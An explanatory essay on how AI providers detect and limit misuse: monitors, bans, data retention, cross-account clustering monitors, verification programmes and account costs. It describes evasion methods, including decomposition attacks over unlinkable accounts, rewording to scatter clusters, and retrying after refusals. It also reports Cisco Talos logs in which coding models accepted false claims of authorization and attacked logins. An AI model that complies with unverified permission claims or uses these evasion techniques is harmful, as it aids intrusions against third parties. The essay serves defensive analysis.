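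An attacker can keep asking questions while earlier ones await review, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing any user with many requests in the queue. They also suggest that reviewers read a few randomly chosen requests, including some from every user, which could reveal attacks that the classifiers never flag. If reviewers found evidence of bioterrorism or an attempted jailbreak, the operator would permanently ban the user.

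Companies already ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half, or almost 7,900 a day (Anthropic, 2026). In the second half, 52,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, so they are a poor measure of how many jailbreakers it catches or how quickly. The low number of reversals is also weak evidence that the bans are accurate, because a wrongly banned user may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

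Investigators can sometimes start from one account and trace the people connected to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The company banned all of the accounts. A ban ends an attack only if the attacker can't easily return under another name or spread the work over many accounts.

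### Searching for a jailbreak and using one

An attacker usually has to find a jailbreak before using it, and the search is much easier to detect than the use. Most attempts fail, and many are obvious. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) needed more than 600,000 queries and drew many flags. Its accounts were exempt from bans, which ordinary users would probably have received.

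A working jailbreak is meant to make harmful requests look harmless, so p, the chance of detecting each request, falls once the attacker has one. Suppose the attacker makes 200 attempts to find a jailbreak, each with a 5% chance of detection, and then asks 50 questions, each with a 0.5% chance. Fewer than one in 25,000 attackers would get through the search unnoticed. An attacker who started with a finished jailbreak would have a 78% chance of getting through all 50 questions unnoticed.

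This gives attackers a strong reason to search elsewhere. They might practise on their own model, or get the jailbreak from someone who has already taken the risk. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It thinks a secret sale to a would-be weapon builder is unlikely, partly because the jailbreak would have to stay hidden from everyone seeking its bounties, and partly because the purchase could expose the buyer.

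Using a jailbreak can take many requests, however, which gives the defender more chances to detect it. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, the four people who got answers to all eight questions spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. If each round had carried a 5% risk of detection, 87% of attackers would have been caught over that one question. Real attackers have no grader, so they might stop sooner with a wrong answer or keep asking for longer. The four were breaking an early system, and a better jailbreak might need less adjustment from one question to the next.

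When the operator learns of a jailbreak, it can also search past traffic for similar requests, as Redwood Research suggests, and find users the monitor missed at the time. This works only for traffic the operator has kept.

### What the operator is allowed to keep

Many businesses buy access to models under zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has responded. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes, and the provider may keep what they flag. Anthropic, for example, may hold a flagged session for up to two years whatever the customer's arrangement, according to its *API and data retention*. But the provider loses everything that looked harmless at the time, which it would need to recognize a pattern spread over many requests or to search past requests for a newly discovered jailbreak.

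On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring every organization that uses its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Little changed for individual subscribers, whose conversations it already kept. Anthropic argued that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion can be detected only by looking across many requests. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic itself assumes that a weapons project could last several months, so a slow attacker's early requests can be deleted before the last ones arrive.

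Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, because many of them are not allowed to let an outsider hold or read their clients' information. In September Anthropic offered them a compromise, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it could see less of their activity than under the June rule. In late November its general rule was still to keep data for 30 days unless it expressly authorized an exception.

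OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content. OpenAI can still use the alert to decide whether to act against an account.

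Both designs keep the automated search across requests but leave the customer to read flagged material. That should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials or an employee is misusing its account, because the bank wants to know. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's flags would then go to the people it was trying to catch. OpenAI would learn that something was wrong, but its staff couldn't read the content to tell the one real flag from the 200 false ones. Large regulated companies are unlikely attackers, so this weakness may matter little if the providers are careful about which customers they admit.

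### Whether a service still needs robust models

The Redwood Research essay began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that the danger of catastrophic misuse was a good reason to do more research on adversarial robustness. Models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, and monitors are models with the same weakness. Greenblatt and Shlegeris answered that a company running a service could use monitoring, human review and bans to keep the danger low, even with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time.

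O'Gara's main objection was cost. If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each request, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests takes up 75 minutes of the reviewer's time. That costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, so a company could spend most of its revenue on reading every request. Monitors that safely discard 99% of requests cut that cost by 99%, but O'Gara pointed out that attacks on such detectors often succeed in half or all of the attempts.

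Greenblatt replied with the example of the most suspicious 0.1%, where the monitor has to catch only one of the hundred harmful requests that an attacker sends. He also suspected that those attack results came from people who could try repeatedly against the detector, which users could not do on a service that bans them. O'Gara agreed that this was true of the paper in question, but noted that others had done about as well against Claude, which had several layers of defence. As far as O'Gara knew, Anthropic did not then ban people for attempted misuse, so nobody had tested the banning part of the plan.

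By the end, O'Gara and Greenblatt held similar views. O'Gara thought simple monitoring might be fairly effective and cheap, and Greenblatt thought more robust models would help considerably. O'Gara still worried that new attacks, especially through images, might get past monitors more than 95% of the time. A 95% success rate leaves a 5% chance of detection, which is what Greenblatt's example assumes. Such a monitor is good enough if the failed attacks are spread randomly among attackers, but it is nearly useless if they all come from people without the right technique, and we can't tell which is the case from the success rate alone.

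Greenblatt and Shlegeris also acknowledge that with more than 200 attackers, one might get lucky. If each has a 0.6% chance, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 70%. They propose shutting down the service or tightening its checks once more than three FBI investigations are open. If attackers came one after another, the chance that any of them finished before the fourth was caught would be only about 2%. Like the rest of the scheme, this rule assumes that the operator's monitors detect attackers, because an undetected attacker would not prompt an investigation.

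The argument therefore depends mainly on the premises that serious harm takes many requests and that no technique fools all the monitors every time. The exact numbers matter much less. With a catch rate of 1% per request instead of 5%, an attacker who needs 500 requests is still caught 99% of the time. O'Gara has the better case on the second premise, because a service does need robust monitors, though in a weaker sense than researchers usually seek. The monitors can fail often, as long as no attacker can make them fail at will.

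Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose a test using red teams of biologists and language-model experts. Each team would know the general design of the defences and try to get 50 varied bioterrorism questions past them. If each question had an independent 5% chance of being detected, a team would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once. They want several different teams, which makes sense because only one team might know a technique that always works.

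The first premise may weaken as models improve, since a more capable model could give a novice in a few answers what now takes hundreds. Long tasks have the opposite effect, because an AI agent that works for hours on one instruction produces many intermediate steps for a monitor to check. OpenAI notes that risks can develop during an agent's task.

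## When the attacker spreads the work across accounts

An attacker who sends a hundred harmful requests from one account, each with a 5% chance of detection, will almost certainly lose the account before finishing. If the attacker sends each request from a different account, the monitor still catches about five, but the attacker gets answers to the rest and can retry the blocked requests from new accounts. The attacker can also make each request harder to detect by asking for less in it.

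### Harmless-looking parts

A decomposition attack splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025), an updated version of the benchmark on covert adversaries mentioned earlier, describes how an attacker can do this with two models. The attacker uses a weak model under their control, without safeguards, to split the task into questions. They put these questions to a strong, well-guarded model and use the weak model to assemble the answers. The questions don't need to trick the strong model, because it would answer any of them for an ordinary user.

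*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) divided the work of building a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures someone to it) among AI agents. One agent copied a login page on the pretext of a website migration, and another drafted a password-reset email. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time sees only a routine office task, because the evidence of harm is in the other conversations.

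Monitors do much better when all the parts appear in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for such attacks. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the monitors often failed to raise their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the task, which is when a service needs it.

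Isak and Dressman measured how much attackers gain by using separate conversations. They gave nine models two tasks, the phishing kit and an incendiary device, and ran each task 20 times in three ways. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Average success was 18.7% when everything was in one prompt, 26% when the parts came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part was sent in a new conversation. Splitting the work made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

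For harder tasks, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best conventional jailbreak. By decomposing the questions into parts, the attacker got 50.6% right. Some of that would come from guessing, but the weak model alone did little better than chance. The parts were also harder to recognize than jailbreaks. A classifier trained on examples of both reached an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts.

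### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

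The group's own software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a system for flaws or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The software tracked the attack and combined the results, so the agents never needed information about the whole operation. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

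Anthropic credits the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which peaked at several operations per second, so a slower attacker would probably have been harder to find. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. Because Anthropic could see all the traffic, it was able to find an attack whose individual pieces looked innocent, but only after some victims had been hacked. Anthropic didn't disclose how the group had divided the work among accounts, so we don't know how hard the accounts were to connect.

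Attackers have since put more effort into hiding such connections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend the attack traffic with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic also found operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. The operators wanted Claude's answers as training data, but someone planning an intrusion could use the same kind of pool.

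### Adding up one user's history

If the attacker stays on one account, the operator can judge all of that account's conversations together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them as a set. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The monitor keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent ones so that an attacker can't push the evidence out of its memory by asking harmless questions. Even so, enough harmless questions raised the false positive rate considerably.

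Isak and Dressman keep a record of what the user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A language model then reads the answers from each session and marks which components they contain, giving a row of ones and zeros, v. After m sessions, the user's inventory is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ.

Once a user has a component, Magnet keeps it in that user's inventory, and harmless sessions add nothing. Magnet flags anyone who has collected a set fraction of the components for any listed attack. In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%.

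Magnet can recognize only attacks that experts have already broken down, and only if the attacker keeps using one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints or IP addresses, because it is harder to spread work across many of these than across many user IDs.

### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown and colleagues designed their 2026 monitor to catch attackers who use many accounts, and they built such an attack to test it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b acted as supervisor and gave separate GPT-5.2 agents small jobs disguised as ordinary engineering. On ten difficult hacking exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and about 37% with the agents' help. It solved 40% without the disguise, so hiding the purpose only slightly reduced its success. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught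 only 20% of the attacks split across conversations, but nearly all of those kept in a single conversation.

The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, e. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares e with the centre c of every existing cluster, a group of similar texts from any account. It picks the cluster with the largest product e · c, or starts a new one if even the best match is poor.
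4. It stores the request and its score in that cluster, removes duplicates and adds up the highest scores there.
5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has built up enough suspicion, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger the last step, while a cluster needs its five highest scores to total 1.5. Five accounts each send one request that scores 0.35. None of the requests would reach the threshold alone, but together they score 1.75, so the language model reads them side by side. Its instructions are to give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one.

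The system compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every past conversation, which takes far less computing. Few requests reach the language model in the last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid attacks on 50 tasks among harmless conversations with coding and web agents. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

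| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor compares | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also acted sooner. At a stricter setting, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. At this setting, it caught 85% of campaigns while interrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9% to catch as many.

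Brown and colleagues report that this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. A popular service may well have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false positive rates are also high for a product. Even 1.47% is about 30 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse, although the two tests used different traffic. At these rates, the monitor looks more useful for choosing accounts to investigate than for refusing requests automatically.

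Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check several related clusters for each request.

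The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the team hadn't expected. People developing a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it, and the monitor could match these even when the tester switched user IDs. It may therefore link an attacker who returns under a new name after a ban to their earlier attempts. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still evade the monitor.

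### Linked requests and pooled answers

Similar requests do not necessarily come from the same attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish between a linkable group and an access coalition. A linkable group is a set of requests the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. An access coalition is a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them.

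Coalitions and linkable groups often differ. An attacker with three unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over three linkable groups. Conversely, some of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one linkable group could serve several coalitions.

Suppose three new accounts request parts A, B and C of a harmful program. They may belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need one part for honest work. If the requests, accounts and times are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker succeed in the first case, and blocking any of them turns away an honest user in the second. A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because it still has only the record of requests.

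Sun and colleagues calculated the best that any defender could do in this position. They imagined one with the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which part each request would supply. The attacker gets one try at each part, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones for the same parts. The lowest achievable rate of attack success is then

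attack success = 1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D,

where B is the average number of harmless requests the defender is willing to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The defender needs to withhold only one part of each task, so it chooses the part that the fewest harmless users want. D is the sum of those smallest numbers. A defender willing to block half of D can halve the attacker's success.

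The defender does much better if account histories separate attackers from other users. If the harmless requests for a part come from established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the defender can block only the new accounts. In the team's data, this reduced attack success to zero while denying about 0.8% of harmless requests for the parts. When the harmless users also had new accounts, stopping every attack meant denying 17.5% of those requests, even though the requests were worded the same way.

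### What retries do

Both figures assume that the attacker gives up on a part after one refusal. In a simplified example, a task has four necessary parts, and the service blocks 1% of requests for them at random. The attacker gets all four on the first try with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. With two tries per part, the attacker misses a part only if the service blocks both, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. This raises the chance of getting all four to 0.9999⁴, or 99.96%.

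For n parts, R tries at each and a share b of requests blocked, the general formula is

attack success = (1 − bᴿ)ⁿ.

| Share of these requests blocked | One try per part | Two tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 66% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 40% | 13% | 50% | 96% |

The attacker needs every part, so the defender only has to withhold one, but retries remove most of this advantage. If the attacker has five tries, even blocking 40% of requests stops only one attack in 25, and it would make the service useless to many honest users.

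The formula assumes that each try's outcome is independent. A real service could remember which part it had refused and keep refusing it. But honest users with new accounts also retry, so the service would keep refusing them too and soon reach its limit on false blocks. Sun and colleagues calculated attack success against their ideal defender in the favourable case, where harmless users have established accounts, with a limit of 1% on denied requests. It was zero with one try, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

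This result depends on how the operator counts the inconvenience to honest users. If the operator counts a blocked user only once, and only if all of that user's attempts fail, retries don't worsen the ideal defender's trade-off. Persistent refusal then works as well as before, though the users it blocks never get an answer.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. In the team's simulations, a program that varied its requests and accounts based only on whether each request got through had a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for a fixed approach. The service can't learn in the same way, because when it blocks a request, it doesn't find out whether the user was an attacker or honest.

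### Ten policies against 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested defences that a service could actually build. They used 91 harmful programming tasks that commercial models refused when given the whole task. A local model without safeguards couldn't complete the tasks alone, but could when a commercial service supplied the parts, 365 in total. The team generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts and checked that the answers passed the same software tests. They limited each defence to denying at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

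All ten policies failed, either by letting the attacks through or by exceeding the limits. One was a baseline with no defence, and another used exact knowledge of which part each request supplied, which no real service would have. In the main test, the best policy within the limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed with one try per part. On types of task new to the defences, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks after one try and 100% after two.

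Better understanding of the requests was not enough. The policy with exact information stopped every attack when it added up the parts across all accounts, but it also denied 22% of the harmless requests for those parts. When it kept a separate record for each account, an attacker who used a new account for every part always succeeded.

One of the failed defences was adapted from Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor. Another was the system from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the lead author had helped to design a few months earlier. Its developers had trained it to recognize related parts of a harmful goal from their content, without any account information. In their own test, it found more than 76% of malicious goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In the later test, neither system blocked anything within the limits.

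The tests differed in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, so the monitor could look for traces of hacking. In the August study, many harmless users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic probably lies between these extremes, and closer to the August study in subjects like security testing, where professionals routinely make the same requests as attackers. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the cross-account monitor, because the adapted version received only users' requests, whereas the original can also read what an agent has done.

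### Assumptions and ways around the limit

The limit applies only to tasks that an attacker can build entirely from parts the service would give to ordinary users. If one essential part is rarely needed for honest work, the service can refuse it without affecting many honest users. When the test included only one harmless request for each attack request, one monitor within the limits reduced single-try success to 40%, although five tries raised it to 84%. Sun and colleagues selected tasks with many harmless requests for every part. Of 491 candidates, 262 could be completed from separately requested parts, and 91 of those had enough harmless requests. The tasks and requests were synthetic, so we can't tell from the study how many dangerous projects would meet these conditions.

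The attacker also needs a supply of accounts that the service can't connect. A task split into four parts needs only about four accounts, even with a separate account for each part, so a modest charge for opening an account would hardly matter. But for a hacking campaign with thousands of requests, the attacker must either obtain thousands of accounts or reuse some, which lets the monitor combine evidence from each account's earlier requests. Pools like the one linked to Alibaba show that well-funded operators can obtain thousands of accounts. A small criminal group may find this harder, unless it can steal or rent access.

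Sun and colleagues assume the service knows only what it can infer from the requests and their account data. Identity checks could reveal that two accounts belong to the same person, and reports from victims could show which answers someone had combined. When the researchers simulated a defender who knew exactly who was pooling the answers, the defender stopped every attack without denying any harmless requests. The service could also limit what users can do with the answers, for instance by running code only in an isolated environment or by giving powerful tools only to authorized users.

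## Deciding who may use the model

An attacker can split a task over four accounts with almost no effort if anyone can open an account in a minute. The operator can make this harder. It can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for people and organizations it has checked, so that it can judge them on more than the text of their requests.

### Lending a model instead of publishing it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the general approach when few companies practised it. The developer keeps the model and lets others use it only in certain ways. An early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI allowed some uses outright, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

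A hosted service can decide which users and purposes to allow, and it can change those decisions later. Shevlane argued that a developer can't get the same control by publishing a model selectively. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use the model however they liked.

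The bluntest restriction is to withhold a model from everyone, or from everyone except a few partners. An operator can also block whole countries. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI was restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions. But a regional block relies on a connection's apparent location, which an attacker can change by routing traffic through another country. Location also doesn't establish a user's nationality. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its newest models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users.

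Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send. If the cap were 1,000 a day, the automated attack by AISI that needed more than 600,000 queries would take one account about 600 days, but 60 accounts could finish it in about ten. A cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator controls the creation of new accounts.

Operators can also hide internal signals, such as the score that a safety classifier computes for each request. If rewording a request moves the score from 0.97 to 0.95, an attacker who sees both numbers knows that the change helped and can build on it, while one who sees only two refusals can't tell which version did better. For the same reason, an operator can withhold the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. Hiding these signals slows an attacker's search but doesn't stop it, because the attacker can still learn from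 whether each request gets through, as in the simulations by Sun and colleagues.

### One model, two products

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organizations that protect important software received it through Project Glasswing, which grew to roughly 200 partners in early June. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built. Days later, the company judged that its own safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a public model of the same class came less than three months after the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

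Anthropic released its June model, an upgrade to Mythos Preview, as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had the wide safety margin described earlier, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Outside the restricted subjects, the public model performs nearly as well, at least on the one test for which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives both scores. On that benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards being triggered.

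The defender must stay useful to everyone, and the split makes this easier. An operator with only one product must either allow both penetration testers (people hired to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and attackers, or block both. With two products, it can block nearly all of this kind of work on the public one and send the testers to the other. However, the public product, Fable, still has the dangerous abilities, so a universal jailbreak of it would give an attacker much of what Mythos users have.

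### What applicants show and what they give up

In October 2026, Anthropic began letting any security team apply to use the less restricted versions of its models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each covering Mythos and the recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
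| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, often longer |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, and produce a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

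Members give up some privacy and freedom. By default, they must let Anthropic retain their data, although organizations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. They can't use the model to serve their own customers without separate approval. In an approved managed service, the member's staff run the model, and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier, and membership doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology.

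OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. In April 2026 the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a defensive tier, Blue, that individuals can join, and a more permissive one, Red, for organizations. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer from the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also has separate models for security work, and the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval on top of Red. Reduced refusals are off until an approved user switches them on, so a hijacked session doesn't always start with them.

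OpenAI has stricter account security requirements for individuals. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, in addition to the government ID check that Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* says the company doesn't expect its identification requirements to prevent all misuse.

### What a prompt can't prove

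A request to test a website for weaknesses reads the same whether it comes from the site's owner or an attacker. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason for blocking most security work on the company's public models. If the model instead relies on what users say about themselves, attackers can make the same claims as legitimate users.

Attackers often get a model's help by claiming to be authorized. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Cisco Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed by mistake. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to own the target or to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Calling the work a bug bounty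 or a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking exercise on practice systems) also helped. One fraudster wrote into the model's long-term memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so that the claim applied to every later session.

In another case, an operator wanted to mail tens of millions of addresses taken from several unrelated companies' customer lists. The model first flagged the plan as close to phishing. When the operator replied that the people had once been users of his own site, the model reversed its assessment and supplied an explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names.

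The models were inconsistent about requiring proof of authorization. In 64 sessions with a Brazilian operator, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorization. Yet after short assertions such as "it's my own site", it attacked logins, and one log recorded about 1.9 million attempted passwords. Even a model that asks for authorization usually has no way to check the document it receives. The investigators, too, often couldn't tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model.

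The study shows that a simple false statement was enough for some working criminals. It doesn't show how often such claims succeed, because Cisco Talos gives no count of attempts and saw only people careless enough to expose their files.

Bayes' rule explains why checks outside the conversation do better. After the operator sees a piece of evidence E, the odds that a user is an attacker become

odds after = odds before · P(E | attacker) / P(E | honest user).

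Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 people asking the model for exploits are attackers. If everyone claims to have permission, the claim doesn't help the operator tell attackers from honest users. If the operator instead asks for a professional certificate and a client reference, which 60% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers can produce, it admits 59,400 honest users and 20 attackers. The share of attackers falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,000, but the operator also turns away 39,600 honest users.

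A check of this kind gives the defender a way to tell honest users from attackers, which the ideal defender of Sun and colleagues lacked when both had new accounts. The public model also no longer has to judge users' claims that they have permission. The classifiers can block an exploit whatever explanation the user gives, and the user can take that explanation to the people who review applications.

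### The price of a fresh account

Checks on ordinary accounts matter too, because an attacker has to replace each account that the operator bans. Let F be the number of flags that an attacker draws while searching for a jailbreak, k the number of flags that leads to a ban, and a the price of a new account. Then

cost of accounts = (F / k) · a.

Take an invented search that draws 100,000 flags.

| Operator bans after | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $50 each |
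|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 10,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 flags | 33,334 | about $67,000 | about $1.7 million |
| 1 flag | 100,000 | $200,000 | $5 million |

The operator can raise the attacker's costs by banning accounts sooner, but this also bans more honest users. Raising the price of an account harms honest users less, since each pays it once while this attacker pays it 10,000 times. Linking accounts to the same buyer also raises the attacker's costs. If each ban lets the operator find and ban four unused accounts from the same buyer, an attacker facing bans after 10 flags needs 50,000 accounts instead of 10,000, which cost $100,000 at $2 each or $2.5 million at $50 each.

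Attackers can reduce these costs. The redesigned attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of up to 7.3, which would lower the $500,000 cost to about $68,000. Jailbreaks can also be reused, so someone who spends $500,000 on one could break even by selling it to 100 buyers for $5,000 each. The four accounts for a task in four parts would still cost only $8 at the lower price and $200 at the higher one.

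So account prices mainly deter people who have little money and have to search noisily on the hosted model. A state agency could pay any sum in the table, but money alone isn't enough to get verified accounts, because 10,000 of them would require 10,000 people or firms able to pass the checks.

### Stolen, resold and borrowed accounts

Attackers can avoid the full cost of access by stealing someone else's key. One French-speaking operator in the Cisco Talos study ran software that broke into web applications and collected the passwords and keys stored there. Its target list held 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files included data from 54 of them. Such software could collect the key to an AI service as easily as any other. A stolen key costs the thief almost nothing and comes with its owner's clean history. If the owner belongs to a verified tier, the thief gets that access too.

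This is why the programmes have so many rules about logging in. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. OpenAI requires a hardware key whose login credential can't be copied to another device, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. An intruder who controls a member's computer could still get past much of this.

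Resellers are harder to see because they put many customers behind one account. The model's operator can't tell which customer sent a request, and a ban affects all of them at once. Both companies forbid members to pass on their access, but there is still demand for it. A Chinese-speaking person in the Cisco Talos logs had an AI assistant work on a gateway that connects customers to many companies' models and bills them for their use, aiming to use the models without enough credit.

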